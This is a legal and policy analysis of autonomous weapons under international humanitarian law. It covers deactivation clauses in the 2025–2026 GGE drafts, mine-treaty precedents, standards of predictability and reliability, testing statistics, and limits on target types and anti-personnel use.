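A link can also fail without jamming. In early February 2026, the American company SpaceX cut off Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using without authorisation. Ukraine had complained that some of them were guiding attack drones. An army that relies on a commercial network to send abort commands can lose that ability if the company cuts off its access.

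Jamming does not always make a link infeasible. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. The fibre can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range, so it would not suit a munition that circles for hours. But a commander who has such drones would find it hard to argue that keeping control of a short-range attack was impossible.

Someone also has to decide before launch what a drone will do if it loses its link. It could continue its mission, circle without attacking until the link returns, fly home or destroy itself. If it stops attacking, the enemy has an easy defence, because a jammer protects every target in range. If it continues, the officer cannot cancel the attack when the enemy is most active. An officer who expects jamming and chooses to let the drone continue should judge the launch as if the drone had no abort function.

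Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lose communications must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. They may therefore finish an attack that a person chose. This rule is sensible for semi-autonomous weapons, but it cannot simply be extended to a weapon whose purpose is to find targets that no operator has selected.

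### Rules for mines that nobody controls

States dealt with a similar problem in 1907, when they worried about sea mines drifting into merchant ships. Hague Convention VIII forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss.

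The one-hour limit starts when control of the mine is lost, not when the mine is laid. A similar rule for drones would start a timer when the link fails, which would cover both jamming and broken equipment. It would also remove much of the reason for buying a drone that can operate without a link. The 1907 negotiators had an easier task because a mine that has drifted from where it was laid is seldom much use to its owner.

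Compliance has been poor at times. Mines drifted across the Black Sea after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that September one damaged a Romanian minesweeper, which it would not have done if it had become harmless after breaking loose.

Amended Protocol II has more detailed rules for land mines. They apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and to hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas:

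- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature.
- With both features together, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days, and up to ten could still work after 120 days. If all 1,000 had to rely on their backups, only about 1% of the backups could fail.

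An army may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these features if it marks the perimeter, has military personnel monitor the area, and uses fences or other means to keep civilians out. Guards and fences can replace a deadline because a mine stays where it is. A fence around a drone's search area would have to be enormous, and the drone might fly out of the area. Most states have since banned anti-personnel mines, so these rules now matter mainly for the states that have not.

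The rules for anti-vehicle mines are looser. Scattered anti-vehicle mines must have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no maximum failure rate. The backup must disable the mine when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which the army placed it.

The ICRC uses nearly the same formula for autonomous weapons that a user cannot deactivate. It wants these weapons to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, plus a backup that stops them once they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were launched. This version is stricter because it has no exception for feasibility. But the test of military purpose fits poorly with the duty to cancel an attack. At three o'clock, the drone in the valley still serves its purpose because there are tanks left to destroy, but the refugees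 are in danger.

A closer precedent for modern weapons is the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its ban exempts certain munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must detect and engage a single target object and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Some sensor-fused munitions meet these conditions. More than 100 states have therefore accepted built-in deactivation as a condition for keeping one kind of autonomous weapon, although the United States, Russia and Ukraine are not parties to the convention.

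The mine protocol's periods of 30 and 120 days would be too long to be useful for a drone with six hours of fuel. Its method would be easier to apply, since states could set a deadline, a maximum failure rate and a backup, and engineers could test weapons against all three. The protocol also weakens the argument that the law of war cannot work with fixed numbers, at least when those numbers describe a machine's performance.

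### The deactivation clause from December 2025 to September 2026

Under the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 (section III, paragraph 7D), states should ensure that a weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

The "and/or" lets a state give the operator an abort command, build in a timer, or do both. A Harpy-type munition with a timer and no receiver would comply, even if adding a receiver were cheap and easy. The ICRC's position is stricter, because it normally requires timely human deactivation and accepts an automatic mechanism only for weapons that don't allow it. The draft also doesn't require a backup or define "timely". In the lorry example, a command that takes effect after 7 seconds would be timely if the munition waits before diving, but useless if it doesn't.

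Some flexibility is reasonable because a strict requirement that a human be able to abort an attack would exclude weapons that operate beyond radio range or underwater, including some that pose little danger to civilians. But the draft could have allowed those weapons and still required this ability wherever feasible.

By July 2026, paragraph 36 of the draft report included a measure on deactivation. In August, the ICRC asked that the measures in that paragraph keep all their detail. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, described the deactivation measure as the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon and urged delegations to keep it. On 3 September, the chair went through the main changes in his new draft without mentioning deactivation, according to the United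 Nations transcript.

The public statements therefore mention the measure as late as the final week, but they do not show whether "and/or" remained in the text the group adopted on 4 September. Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down". According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said shortly before adoption that the neighbouring clause on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". On that reading, a drone that lost its link could fly itself home if someone had approved this before launch.

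Quoting the December wording as the one states agreed on would be a mistake. The difference between "and" and "or" has little legal effect for a commander for now, because the duty to cancel an attack still comes from Article 57 and customary law. It would matter more in a treaty, where an off switch would be required under "and" but optional under "or".

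## How predictable and reliable a weapon must be

An officer who cannot recall a drone has to rely on a prelaunch forecast of what it will strike. IHL does not specify how good that forecast must be. A standard is hard to set because a weapon can perform well in one respect and badly in another.

### Predictable, reliable, accurate and explainable

Predictability is how well users can foresee a weapon's actions and their effects in given circumstances. Reliability is how consistently the weapon performs as intended in those circumstances. Accuracy can mean how close a strike lands to the selected target, or how often the software labels objects correctly. A weapon is explainable if people can work out why it produced a particular output, such as labelling a lorry as a troop carrier.

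A munition that seeks out radars can be reliable without being very predictable. It may dive on an emitting radar every time, as its designers intended, but the user still cannot tell which radar it will find or who will be standing beside it. If about one fuse in five fails in a batch of old mines, the mines are unreliable, but an army that knows the failure rate can still predict how the batch will perform.

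A drone that lands within half a metre of whatever it selects may still select the wrong target, such as a school bus. If a pressure-plate mine explodes under the same bus, the cause is easy to explain, because the weight of the bus set it off. By contrast, a neural network, software that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, may label vehicles correctly in 99% of tests even though nobody can list the features it relies on.

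Delegations at the expert group's last session also argued about traceability. The University of Nottingham, an observer, defined it as recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour, according to a United Nations transcript. A flight log might show that a munition dived at a bus at 14:07 after giving it a match score of 0.93. The strike would be traceable, but investigators could not tell from the log why the bus scored so high.

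In the ICRC's analysis, an autonomous weapon's performance depends on several steps. The target profile has to describe military objectives, the sensor has to detect the right information, the software or fuse has to respond to it correctly, and the strike has to land where it should. If each step works 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence works only about 89% of the time. A manufacturer's figure for the last step alone is therefore not much use to a commander.

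### The blind-firing argument

The ICRC bases its argument on the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which an attacker cannot obey without knowing roughly what the weapon will do. If a weapon leaves its users unable to "understand, predict or explain" its output, the ICRC considers its use "tantamount to blind firing".

A weapon would be indiscriminate by nature if nobody knew how it would behave in any of its normal uses. If the only unknown is how its sensor behaves in snow, only attacks in snow would be indiscriminate.

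The ICRC says users should understand how the sensors work, how the target profile is defined, and what could go wrong, including through tampering or enemy deception. It compares this to precision-guided bombs, where a user has to know whether a bomb follows a laser or a satellite signal, because smoke can defeat laser guidance and false signals can defeat satellite guidance. The ICRC also holds that activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger a strike, besides enemy military vehicles, is an indiscriminate attack.

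The argument is more convincing when applied to attacks than to weapons. Someone who fires blindly into a quarry that contains only enemy tanks endangers no civilians. Similarly, a very unpredictable munition might be lawful over an empty stretch of sea if it has too little fuel to reach anything else. To prove that the munition is indiscriminate by nature, a critic would have to show either that users cannot confine its effects even there or that armies would not normally use it in such places.

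The argument also combines the abilities to predict, understand and explain a weapon's behavior, which do not matter equally. A user must be able to predict what a weapon will do in order to direct it. Understanding and explanation help mostly by making the prediction more trustworthy, especially in untested conditions.

### Three objections

Soldiers have long used weapons whose workings they cannot explain. Few people who fire a heat-seeking missile could describe how its seeker processes a signal, and no court has required them to. The ICRC's own comparison with guided bombs suggests that users need to know only a few practical facts, which an instructor could teach in an afternoon.

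However, the missile's engineers can usually explain it. They chose what the seeker responds to, so they can warn that flares will distract it. The engineers of a neural network may not know what would mislead it in a similar way. If most of the training pictures of troop carriers show them on dirt roads, the software may partly rely on the road, and nobody may notice until it mistakes a farmer's van on a dirt road for a troop carrier. The objection therefore shows that not every soldier must be able to explain the software, but someone still needs to know under what conditions it fails.

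Another objection is that every weapon's performance is a matter of probability. Gunners know that their shells scatter. If half land within 50 metres of the aim point and nearly all within 150, a commander can draw a circle on a map and check whether a school is inside it, so nobody calls this blind firing.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but recognition errors can land farther from the intended target than artillery errors. A shell that misses still lands near the place someone chose, while a drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may strike it anywhere in the search area. Probabilities are also useful only if they were measured in similar conditions. Gunners have firing tables based on long experience with the same shells, but a force with a new recognition program may have no comparable data for the place it is about to attack.

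The remaining objection is that IHL requires reasonable judgement. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation told the expert group that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". According to another United Nations transcript, the United States went further and said that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system, and that any such wording needs to be connected to existing rules.

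The ICRC can accept most of this. Its proposed treaty rule would require users to predict a weapon's effects only "with a reasonable degree of certainty". But a reasonable judgement needs some basis, and a commander who has no test results and no experience with the weapon cannot reasonably estimate civilian harm, even in good faith. Utrecht University, another observer, likewise called predictability "an implicit operational necessity", according to a United Nations transcript, because the rules on proportionality and precautions rest on the assumption that attackers can foresee effects.

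In practice, the two positions differ less than they appear to. The United States proposed wording under which states should test these weapons and assess their reliability so that people can understand them and use them in compliance with the rules on attack. It objects to a free-standing duty; in its view, poor understanding matters legally only when it undermines an attacker's compliance with some other rule.

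### Weapons that learn after activation

The ICRC is most worried about machine learning that can change how a weapon functions after an attack has begun. The same paper also lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable. This is a much larger group, because many recognition programs learn only during development. Engineers then freeze the software, so it responds to a given image in the same way on every flight. Such a program may be hard to explain, but engineers can test it before launch and expect it to stay the same in flight.

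Learning in flight removes that assurance. For example, a drone might treat a large secondary explosion as confirmation that it has hit a military vehicle. If it destroys two tanks parked under trees and both explode, it begins to give more weight to tree cover. If it then strikes a civilian fuel lorry in an orchard and the lorry explodes, the software counts that as another success. The drone is now using a target profile that nobody has examined, and its mistakes have made that profile worse.

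The blind-firing argument is strong here because the software has changed between the officer's forecast at noon and the strike at four o'clock. The ICRC also holds that a state must review a weapon again if learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Nobody can carry out a legal review during a flight, so a weapon that freely rewrites its own target profile would keep striking with a profile that no reviewer had approved.

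Reviewers can examine the limits on a weapon's learning instead of each result, if those limits narrowly restrict which functions can change and by how much. For example, a munition that learns to correct for crosswind does not change what it attacks. One that could only remove objects from its target profile should become safer for civilians, although an enemy might teach it to ignore tanks.

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group that absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems, and asked for a qualifier such as "adequately". This is true, but it does not justify using every such system. If a weapon cannot be made predictable enough for a crowded valley, an army can use it in a less populated area or turn off its learning.

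### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, often by following simple rules. Its overall behaviour can be hard to predict even when each drone is simple. If every drone moves towards places where its neighbours report targets, one false report could draw thirty of them to the same village.

The ICRC argues that users can predict the behavior of complex swarms only through probability distributions tied to the expected environment, and doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects. It concludes that "such machine learning-based" weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature. The argument does not fully support this conclusion, because a swarm does not have to use machine learning and gunners also use probability distributions.

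A commander can assess the worst possible strike by a swarm without knowing which drone will carry it out or by what route, if every drone uses the same tested target profile and none can leave a defined area. Unexpected movement still matters, for example if ten drones hit one tank and the combined blast reaches a house. A cap on strikes per target would remove much of that risk.

Swarms that combine their sensor readings are harder to assess. Suppose each drone mistakes a certain bus for a troop carrier 10% of the time, and the swarm strikes only when two drones agree. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But if they run the same software and see the bus from the same side, they will tend to make the same mistake, and both could be wrong close to 10% of the time. A designer who assumed independence could therefore underestimate the error rate by a factor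 of nearly ten.

### Paragraphs 32 and 39

States tried to write some of this into the 2026 elements. Additional Protocol I already bans attacks whose effects an attacker cannot limit. Paragraph 32 of the July draft added that users must also be able to anticipate those effects. Utrecht University considered this requirement essentially the same as predictability.

The ICRC said in August that paragraph 32, together with paragraph 39(c), puts the bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The United States objected that paragraph 32 was unclear and would create a new prohibition where existing ones already applied. It is hard to think of a lawful attack that paragraph 32 would forbid, because an attacker who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot assess whether they would be excessive. Duplication is still a reasonable worry, since lawyers tend to assume that a separate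 rule must mean something extra. Türkiye said that "must" in paragraph 32 and elsewhere reflects only existing obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

Paragraph 39, on what states should do over a weapon's life to make its capabilities and effects understandable, caused more disagreement, and its wording on predictability changed repeatedly. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in a January online consultation complained that the December text had dropped earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. In March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group, that understanding a system's effects requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

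| Version | Wording on the four properties |
|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Earlier language missing |
| July 2026 draft | All four present, with "adequately" before "predictable and reliable" |
| Chair's suggestions, August | All four present, without "adequately"; effects must be predictable too |
| Draft of 3 September | "Adequately" reliable, predictable and traceable; "explainable" gone |

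The debate on 2 September explains these changes. Russia said it did not understand what the terms meant or how states would apply them, but offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates supported predictability and reliability but noted that several of the terms had no agreed technical or legal definition. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, although it wanted to keep explainability. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently".

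Pakistan gave the clearest defence of keeping all four concepts: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It argued that people can judge a weapon's anticipated effects only if its behaviour is predictable, and that the judgement is meaningful only if the weapon behaves that way consistently. Investigators then need traceability and explainability to establish what happened and who was responsible. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan called the four concepts "the load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability.

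The next morning the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms under IHL. According to the United Nations, his revised draft asked states to ensure that people are able to understand the weapons, because it is difficult to ensure that they actually do. Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted the removal of "explainable". The University of Nottingham complained that "adequately reliable" set no clear standard, and offered definitions of all four terms.

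Pakistan's distinction suggests that removing explainability harms investigations more than decisions before an attack. A commander can often rely on a good test record without knowing why the software works. But if a weapon strikes a bus by mistake, investigators who cannot explain the error may not be able to tell whether it will happen again.

The provision on understanding a weapon was renumbered again before adoption and is probably paragraph 38 in the adopted report. On 4 September, Türkiye referred to legal reviews as paragraph 37, one number lower than in the previous day's draft. When the chair presented the adopted report a week later, he described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood", according to the United Nations' record. That phrase doesn't specify who must be able to understand them, so it could be met if an engineer at the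 manufacturer understands the weapon but the officer who launches it does not.

### Possible minimum standards

None of these drafts set a minimum level of performance, and neither does any general rule of IHL. The terms "adequately" and "sufficiently" leave open what level would be adequate, and there are four plausible answers.

States could require an autonomous weapon to do at least as well as a person at the same task. The result would depend on whether the comparison is with a rested expert or a frightened conscript. An average can also hide new kinds of error. A program might beat soldiers at recognising vehicles overall and still mistake ambulances for troop carriers whenever snow covers their markings, which few soldiers would do. A person who is unsure can hold fire, so a fair test would have to let both the person and the machine decline to shoot.

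Comparing an autonomous weapon with existing weapons is more practical, and it fits the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons. But the standard is low if the existing weapon is a poor one. Being safer than an unguided rocket does little to show that an autonomous weapon is acceptable in a city, where using the rocket might itself be unlawful.

A numerical failure rate would be the easiest standard to check, and the CCW's mine protocol shows that states can agree on one. Mine failures are easier to measure, though, because an inspector can count the mines that remain active. A recognition program can miss a tank or mistake a bus for one, and only the second error harms civilians. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a single accuracy figure would not be enough. The rule would also have to specify whether it counts errors per flight,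 per strike or per object the sensor examines, because the number of civilian objects in view affects how many mistakes the weapon makes.

Numerical reliability standards can also be hard to meet. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. It dropped the requirement in 2017, when too few suitable replacements were available.

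The last option is to require as much predictability and reliability as the circumstances demand, which is roughly what IHL does now. Australia took this approach when it said that a system must be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and ensure compliance with IHL. But two armies can apply this standard to the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions, and outsiders can seldom check either conclusion.

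A combination would work better than any of these alone. States could set a maximum rate of wrongful strikes for each type of weapon under listed conditions, such as daylight, dry weather and open ground. The commander would decide whether the actual conditions match the list and whether that rate is still too high for the place. Engineers could test the weapon against the set rate, and the legal judgement would stay with someone who can see the situation.

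### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer looks at the weapon's normal or expected uses, and might therefore approve a munition for open desert but rule it out for towns.

The article does not require states to follow a particular method, use an outside inspector or publish the result. Ukraine observed at the September session that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties have none. The ICRC wants every state to carry out reviews but considers them insufficient by themselves, partly because they cannot replace agreed international limits. It also argues that reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon before they can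 approve it. A reviewer cannot do this with only the manufacturer's average accuracy figure.

Software makes it harder to decide when a weapon has changed enough to need another review. Imagine a recognition program that misidentifies 20 out of 1,000 buses and 1 out of 1,000 ambulances. An update reduces the errors on buses to 5 but raises those on ambulances to 10. Total errors fall from 21 to 15, which the manufacturer can call an improvement. A reviewer who sees only the total would miss that the program is now ten times as likely to misidentify an ambulance.

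Delegations disagreed about which changes to a weapon should require a review. The draft covered changes that affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. Pakistan thought such reviews mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon, while Russia considered the provision unnecessary. The United States proposed covering only changes that could make all uses unlawful or substantially alter the circumstances in which use is lawful. The United Kingdom preferred to cover changes with a "material impact", according to the United Nations transcript. The American test could cover the ambulance example, but only if someone had measured errors on ambulances separately.

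### What testing can prove

A weapon that never fails in tests may still fail in use. The number of tests determines how much confidence a perfect record deserves.

Let *p* be the chance that a weapon fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some value, testers need a perfect record that would occur no more than 5% of the time if the rate were that high. The boundary is where

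(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 flawless trials. If one trial fails, the number required rises to about 4,750.

Armies can seldom afford to fire 3,000 expensive munitions. Thirty flawless live firings would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%. Even a good weapon can fail the 3,000-round test. A type of munition that fails on average once in 10,000 firings has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

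The result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Four kinds of weather, five kinds of terrain, day and night, and three levels of camouflage make 120 combinations. Spreading 3,000 trials evenly across them gives 25 trials each, and 25 flawless trials show only that the failure rate there is below about 11%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 in every combination would take 360,000 trials.

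Repeated trials may also provide less information than their number suggests, because they may not be independent. An example is testing whether software can recognise lorries by showing it 3,000 pictures of the same ten lorries.

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests, but the simulated sensor and surroundings must resemble the real ones. In the expert group, Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to call for "realistic" simulations, while the United Kingdom thought simulations unnecessary where other methods could establish performance. Utrecht University warned that removing the word "variable" from an earlier draft would allow tests in a narrow range of environments. According to the United Nations transcript, it suggested the wording "representative and anticipated operational environments", which comes closest to what is needed statistically.

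### Performance outside the test conditions

Weapons can fail far more often in war than in tests. Tests of the M85, an Israeli cluster submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, had suggested that around 1% would fail to explode. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), by researchers working with the mine-clearance organisation Norwegian People's Aid, estimated a failure rate of about 10% from an examination of strike sites in southern Lebanon, where Israel used the weapon in 2006. The M85 is a mechanical device without recognition software, which could add other kinds of failure in an autonomous weapon.

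Recognition software can fail more abruptly. In December 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force program that searched sensor data for missiles. Its developers had trained it on views of a single missile from an oblique angle. When they gave it data from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, but its confidence estimate was 90%. A commander who relied on that estimate would have had no warning of the errors. The percentages are only a rough guide because the report came from a general's public remarks, which did not include the number of images.

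Weather has a similar effect on civilian systems. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis and colleagues (2019) added 15 kinds of simulated damage to standard test images, including snow, frost, fog and blur, at five levels of severity. The performance of common object-detection programs fell to between 30 and 60% of its original level. Altering the style of the training images made the programs considerably more robust, so developers can reduce the problem if they anticipate it. Today's programs would probably do better on the same images, but a higher score would still not show how a program responds to kinds of damage that the test left out.

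Deception is harder to test for because an enemy deliberately looks for failures. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The program they targeted misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers designed the stickers for that particular program, and an enemy may not have such good access to a weapon's software. But the experiment shows that random testing can miss a weakness that an enemy can exploit almost every time.

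People can sometimes deceive a detection system without technical knowledge. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a sensor that engineers had spent six days training to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight reached the sensor undetected; the engineers had trained its software on people walking.

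Evading a sensor in this way can endanger civilians, though only indirectly, if an army responds by loosening the target profile so that the weapon misses fewer soldiers or vehicles. The looser profile will also match more civilian objects, and the earlier test results will no longer apply to it.

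## Limits on tasks and types of target

A weapon whose software always recognises objects correctly can still strike them unlawfully, because its sensors measure shape, heat or sound, while the lawfulness of an attack often depends on how people are using the object. How much this matters depends on the weapon's task.

Changes in a target's status are less of a problem for a ship's automatic gun, because an incoming missile cannot become a civilian object in the few seconds before it arrives. The main risk is that an aircraft is misidentified as a missile.

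A drone searching a valley for armoured vehicles must account for many more possibilities. A large tracked vehicle could be a tank, a bulldozer, a wreck or an armoured ambulance. Over six hours, some vehicles will also change hands, drivers or loads, so a correct identification may be wrong four hours later.

### Which classifications stay stable

The ICRC infers from the rule of distinction that users may employ autonomous weapons only against targets "whose legal classification will likely remain stable" between activation and strike. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I lists four ways in which an object can contribute to military action, and some are much more stable than others.

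| Contribution by | Meaning | Example | What could change before the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | The object is military in character | A warship | Little, unless its crew surrenders or abandons it |
| Location | The object occupies a place that matters militarily | A mountain pass | The front moves and the pass no longer matters |
| Purpose | The enemy intends to use the object | A ferry due to carry a battalion tomorrow | The enemy changes its plan |
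| Use | The enemy is using the object now | A school that houses a headquarters | The headquarters moves out |

The ICRC's example of a stable target is an enemy submarine. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of one type of submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, and a submarine does not suddenly become a civilian vessel. The US Navy fielded something similar in the late 1970s. Its CAPTOR mine was a torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water, which detected submarines by sound and did not respond to ships on the surface. But neutral and American submarines are also military by nature, and CAPTOR could not distinguish them from enemy ones, so the navy had to know whose submarines would pass.

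At the other end of the range, the ICRC's August 2026 working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian work before the strike. Suppose the soldiers board at noon, when an officer activates a weapon that will attack that model of bus, and get off at 12:40. At one o'clock the bus is taking people to market. The weapon works as designed and strikes it, because the bus's shape, engine and heat are the same as before.

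Utility trucks are even harder, because soldiers and civilians may drive the same model at the same time. Suppose a district has 200 trucks of one model and soldiers use ten of them. Even if a weapon recognises the model perfectly, 95% of the trucks it identifies will be civilian. The weapon could also look for a second cue, such as men with long objects in the back. If it detects this cue on nine of the ten army trucks, but also on one in ten civilian trucks because farmers carry tools, it will select 9 army trucks and 19 civilian ones, so about two-thirds of its targets will still be civilian.

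These numbers are invented, but the difficulty is real and has little to do with the sensor's quality. The truck's use makes it a lawful target, and the sensor can observe only signs of that use.

Purpose is the hardest criterion to fit into a target profile. To classify the ferry, someone has to work out what the enemy intends, perhaps from an intercepted message or the arrival of a battalion at the quay. The ICRC points out that there is no fixed list of such cues, so nobody can write them into a profile in advance. An officer who knows what the enemy plans to do with the ferry can still attack it with a weapon aimed at that specific ferry.

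### The proposal to allow only objectives by nature

The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, ideally before anyone develops the weapons for other kinds of target.

One objection is that even objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, are not always military objectives, because Article 52(2) also requires that destroying them bring a definite military advantage. Destroying an abandoned tank often does, because the enemy may otherwise tow it away and repair it, but destroying a burnt-out hull usually does not. In August 2022 Ukraine displayed wrecked Russian armour along Kyiv's main street, and crowds, including families, came to look at it. A weapon that searched for the outline of a Russian tank could have found dozens of matches there.

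A better target profile would remove some of these cases. Requiring a hot engine would exclude the wrecks in Kyiv, but also a working tank that had been parked since morning. Armoured ambulances are harder to exclude, because several armies use the American M113 both as a troop carrier and as an ambulance, on almost the same hull. The ambulance is a military vehicle, but the law protects it while it does medical work, and it may well be driving towards the fighting with a hot engine.

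The ICRC allows for this by claiming only that the contribution of these objects is "less variable" and that the risk of hitting something protected is lower. Critics who cite the example of an abandoned tank have shown that the restriction is not enough by itself. The ICRC agrees, since it also proposes limits on time and area and a requirement for supervision.

The same answer applies to the tank surrounded by civilians. It remains a military objective, but the user still has to consider whether the harm to the civilians would be excessive, and a limit on types of target does not make that assessment easier.

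A more serious objection is that the restriction would forbid lawful attacks. An army might know that every truck on a road belongs to the enemy, because the road crosses a minefield and civilians fled the area months ago. Attacking the trucks would be lawful, and sending a munition to find them might be too. Under the restriction, an operator would have to pick each truck, even if jamming made that impossible.

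Small drones are an even more awkward case. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine use shop-bought quadcopters to spot targets for artillery. A quadcopter with a grenade fixed to it is arguably a weapon, and so military by nature, but an unmodified one with a camera is a civilian product that has become a military objective by use. A gun that shoots down every small drone that approaches a trench would break the rule whenever it hit an unmodified drone, even though such a gun endangers few civilians and armies urgently want it.

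The restriction would also affect some forces more than others. An armed group that travels in ordinary pickups would be largely safe from autonomous attack, while a regular army in tanks would not. Supporters can reply that the group could still be attacked by other means, and that allowing autonomous attacks on pickups would endanger civilians who drive them.

On balance, the restriction suits weapons that search for targets better than those that defend a small space against fast-approaching objects. A treaty could exempt the defensive systems by defining their task, for example as engaging any unmanned aircraft that comes within a set distance of a military position. This would allow them to engage a quadcopter but not a bus. The exemption would still need care near airports and towns, where people fly drones for non-military reasons.

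### People as targets

A person's legal status can change faster than that of any vehicle, and the change may leave no trace that a sensor can detect.

Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities can depend on the person's intent. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may not target a thief who plans to sell the weapons for personal gain, because that is an ordinary crime, but they may attack one who is taking them to help the enemy, for as long as the participation lasts. A camera would record the same actions in both cases.

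The signs that a soldier is surrendering or defenceless can be just as ambiguous. The movements of laying down a rifle and raising both hands resemble those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon. Wounded people may lie still, wave incoherently from pain, or crawl towards the enemy in the hope of treatment, which looks much like an attack.

People watching through a drone's camera can sometimes recognize an attempt to surrender. In May 2023, a Russian soldier alone in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. According to the Wall Street Journal, the pilots held off and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, which led him to Ukrainian lines. The pilots had to interpret his gestures without a white flag or an agreed procedure. A weapon that nobody was watching would have needed a profile for recognizing such gestures as surrender.

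Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who is recognised, or "in the circumstances, should be recognized", as defenceless or surrendering. These circumstances are better read as including the attacker's choice of weapon. Otherwise, an army using autonomous weapons could escape the duty by removing every observer, then argue that a strike was lawful because nobody was there to recognise the surrender. A commander who sends an unsupervised weapon against people in a place where some are likely to surrender should expect that it will hit some of them after they have done so.

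### Denial of quarter

Article 40 separately forbids denying quarter, which means refusing to let enemies survive by surrendering. It prohibits ordering that there be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, and conducting hostilities on that basis. The ICRC argues that using anti-personnel autonomous weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness may violate the rule, depending on how and where an army uses them. It is most concerned about swarms and other large-scale use, because repeated strikes would predictably hit people who had already surrendered or become helpless.

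An artillery shell cannot accept a surrender either, yet nobody regards an ordinary bombardment as a denial of quarter. But gunners can stop firing when white flags appear, and a bombardment of a position usually ends so that infantry can take it, which gives survivors someone to surrender to.

The number of munitions and how long they operate seem to matter more than their inability to detect surrender. A single munition that dives on a soldier and explodes differs little from a shell. But if a commander sends a hundred munitions over a trench system, programmed to attack every warm human shape until their batteries run out, nobody in the trenches can save themselves by surrendering, and the commander knows this. That comes close to fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors, even if no one gave such an order.

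### Whether to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons

The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its legal reason is that a general profile of a lawful human target cannot account for all the signs that a person is protected. The group Article 36 also cites the risk of bias. A program trained to recognize fighters from pictures of young men in one region's clothing may treat other young men in those clothes as fighters.

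The ICRC's working paper also covers the use of these weapons outside armed conflict. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Criminals and terrorists might acquire them. These risks are reasons to control the technology, but they do not show that a soldier's use of it in war breaks IHL.

Opponents of a ban can make two kinds of reply, one about sensors and the other about places.

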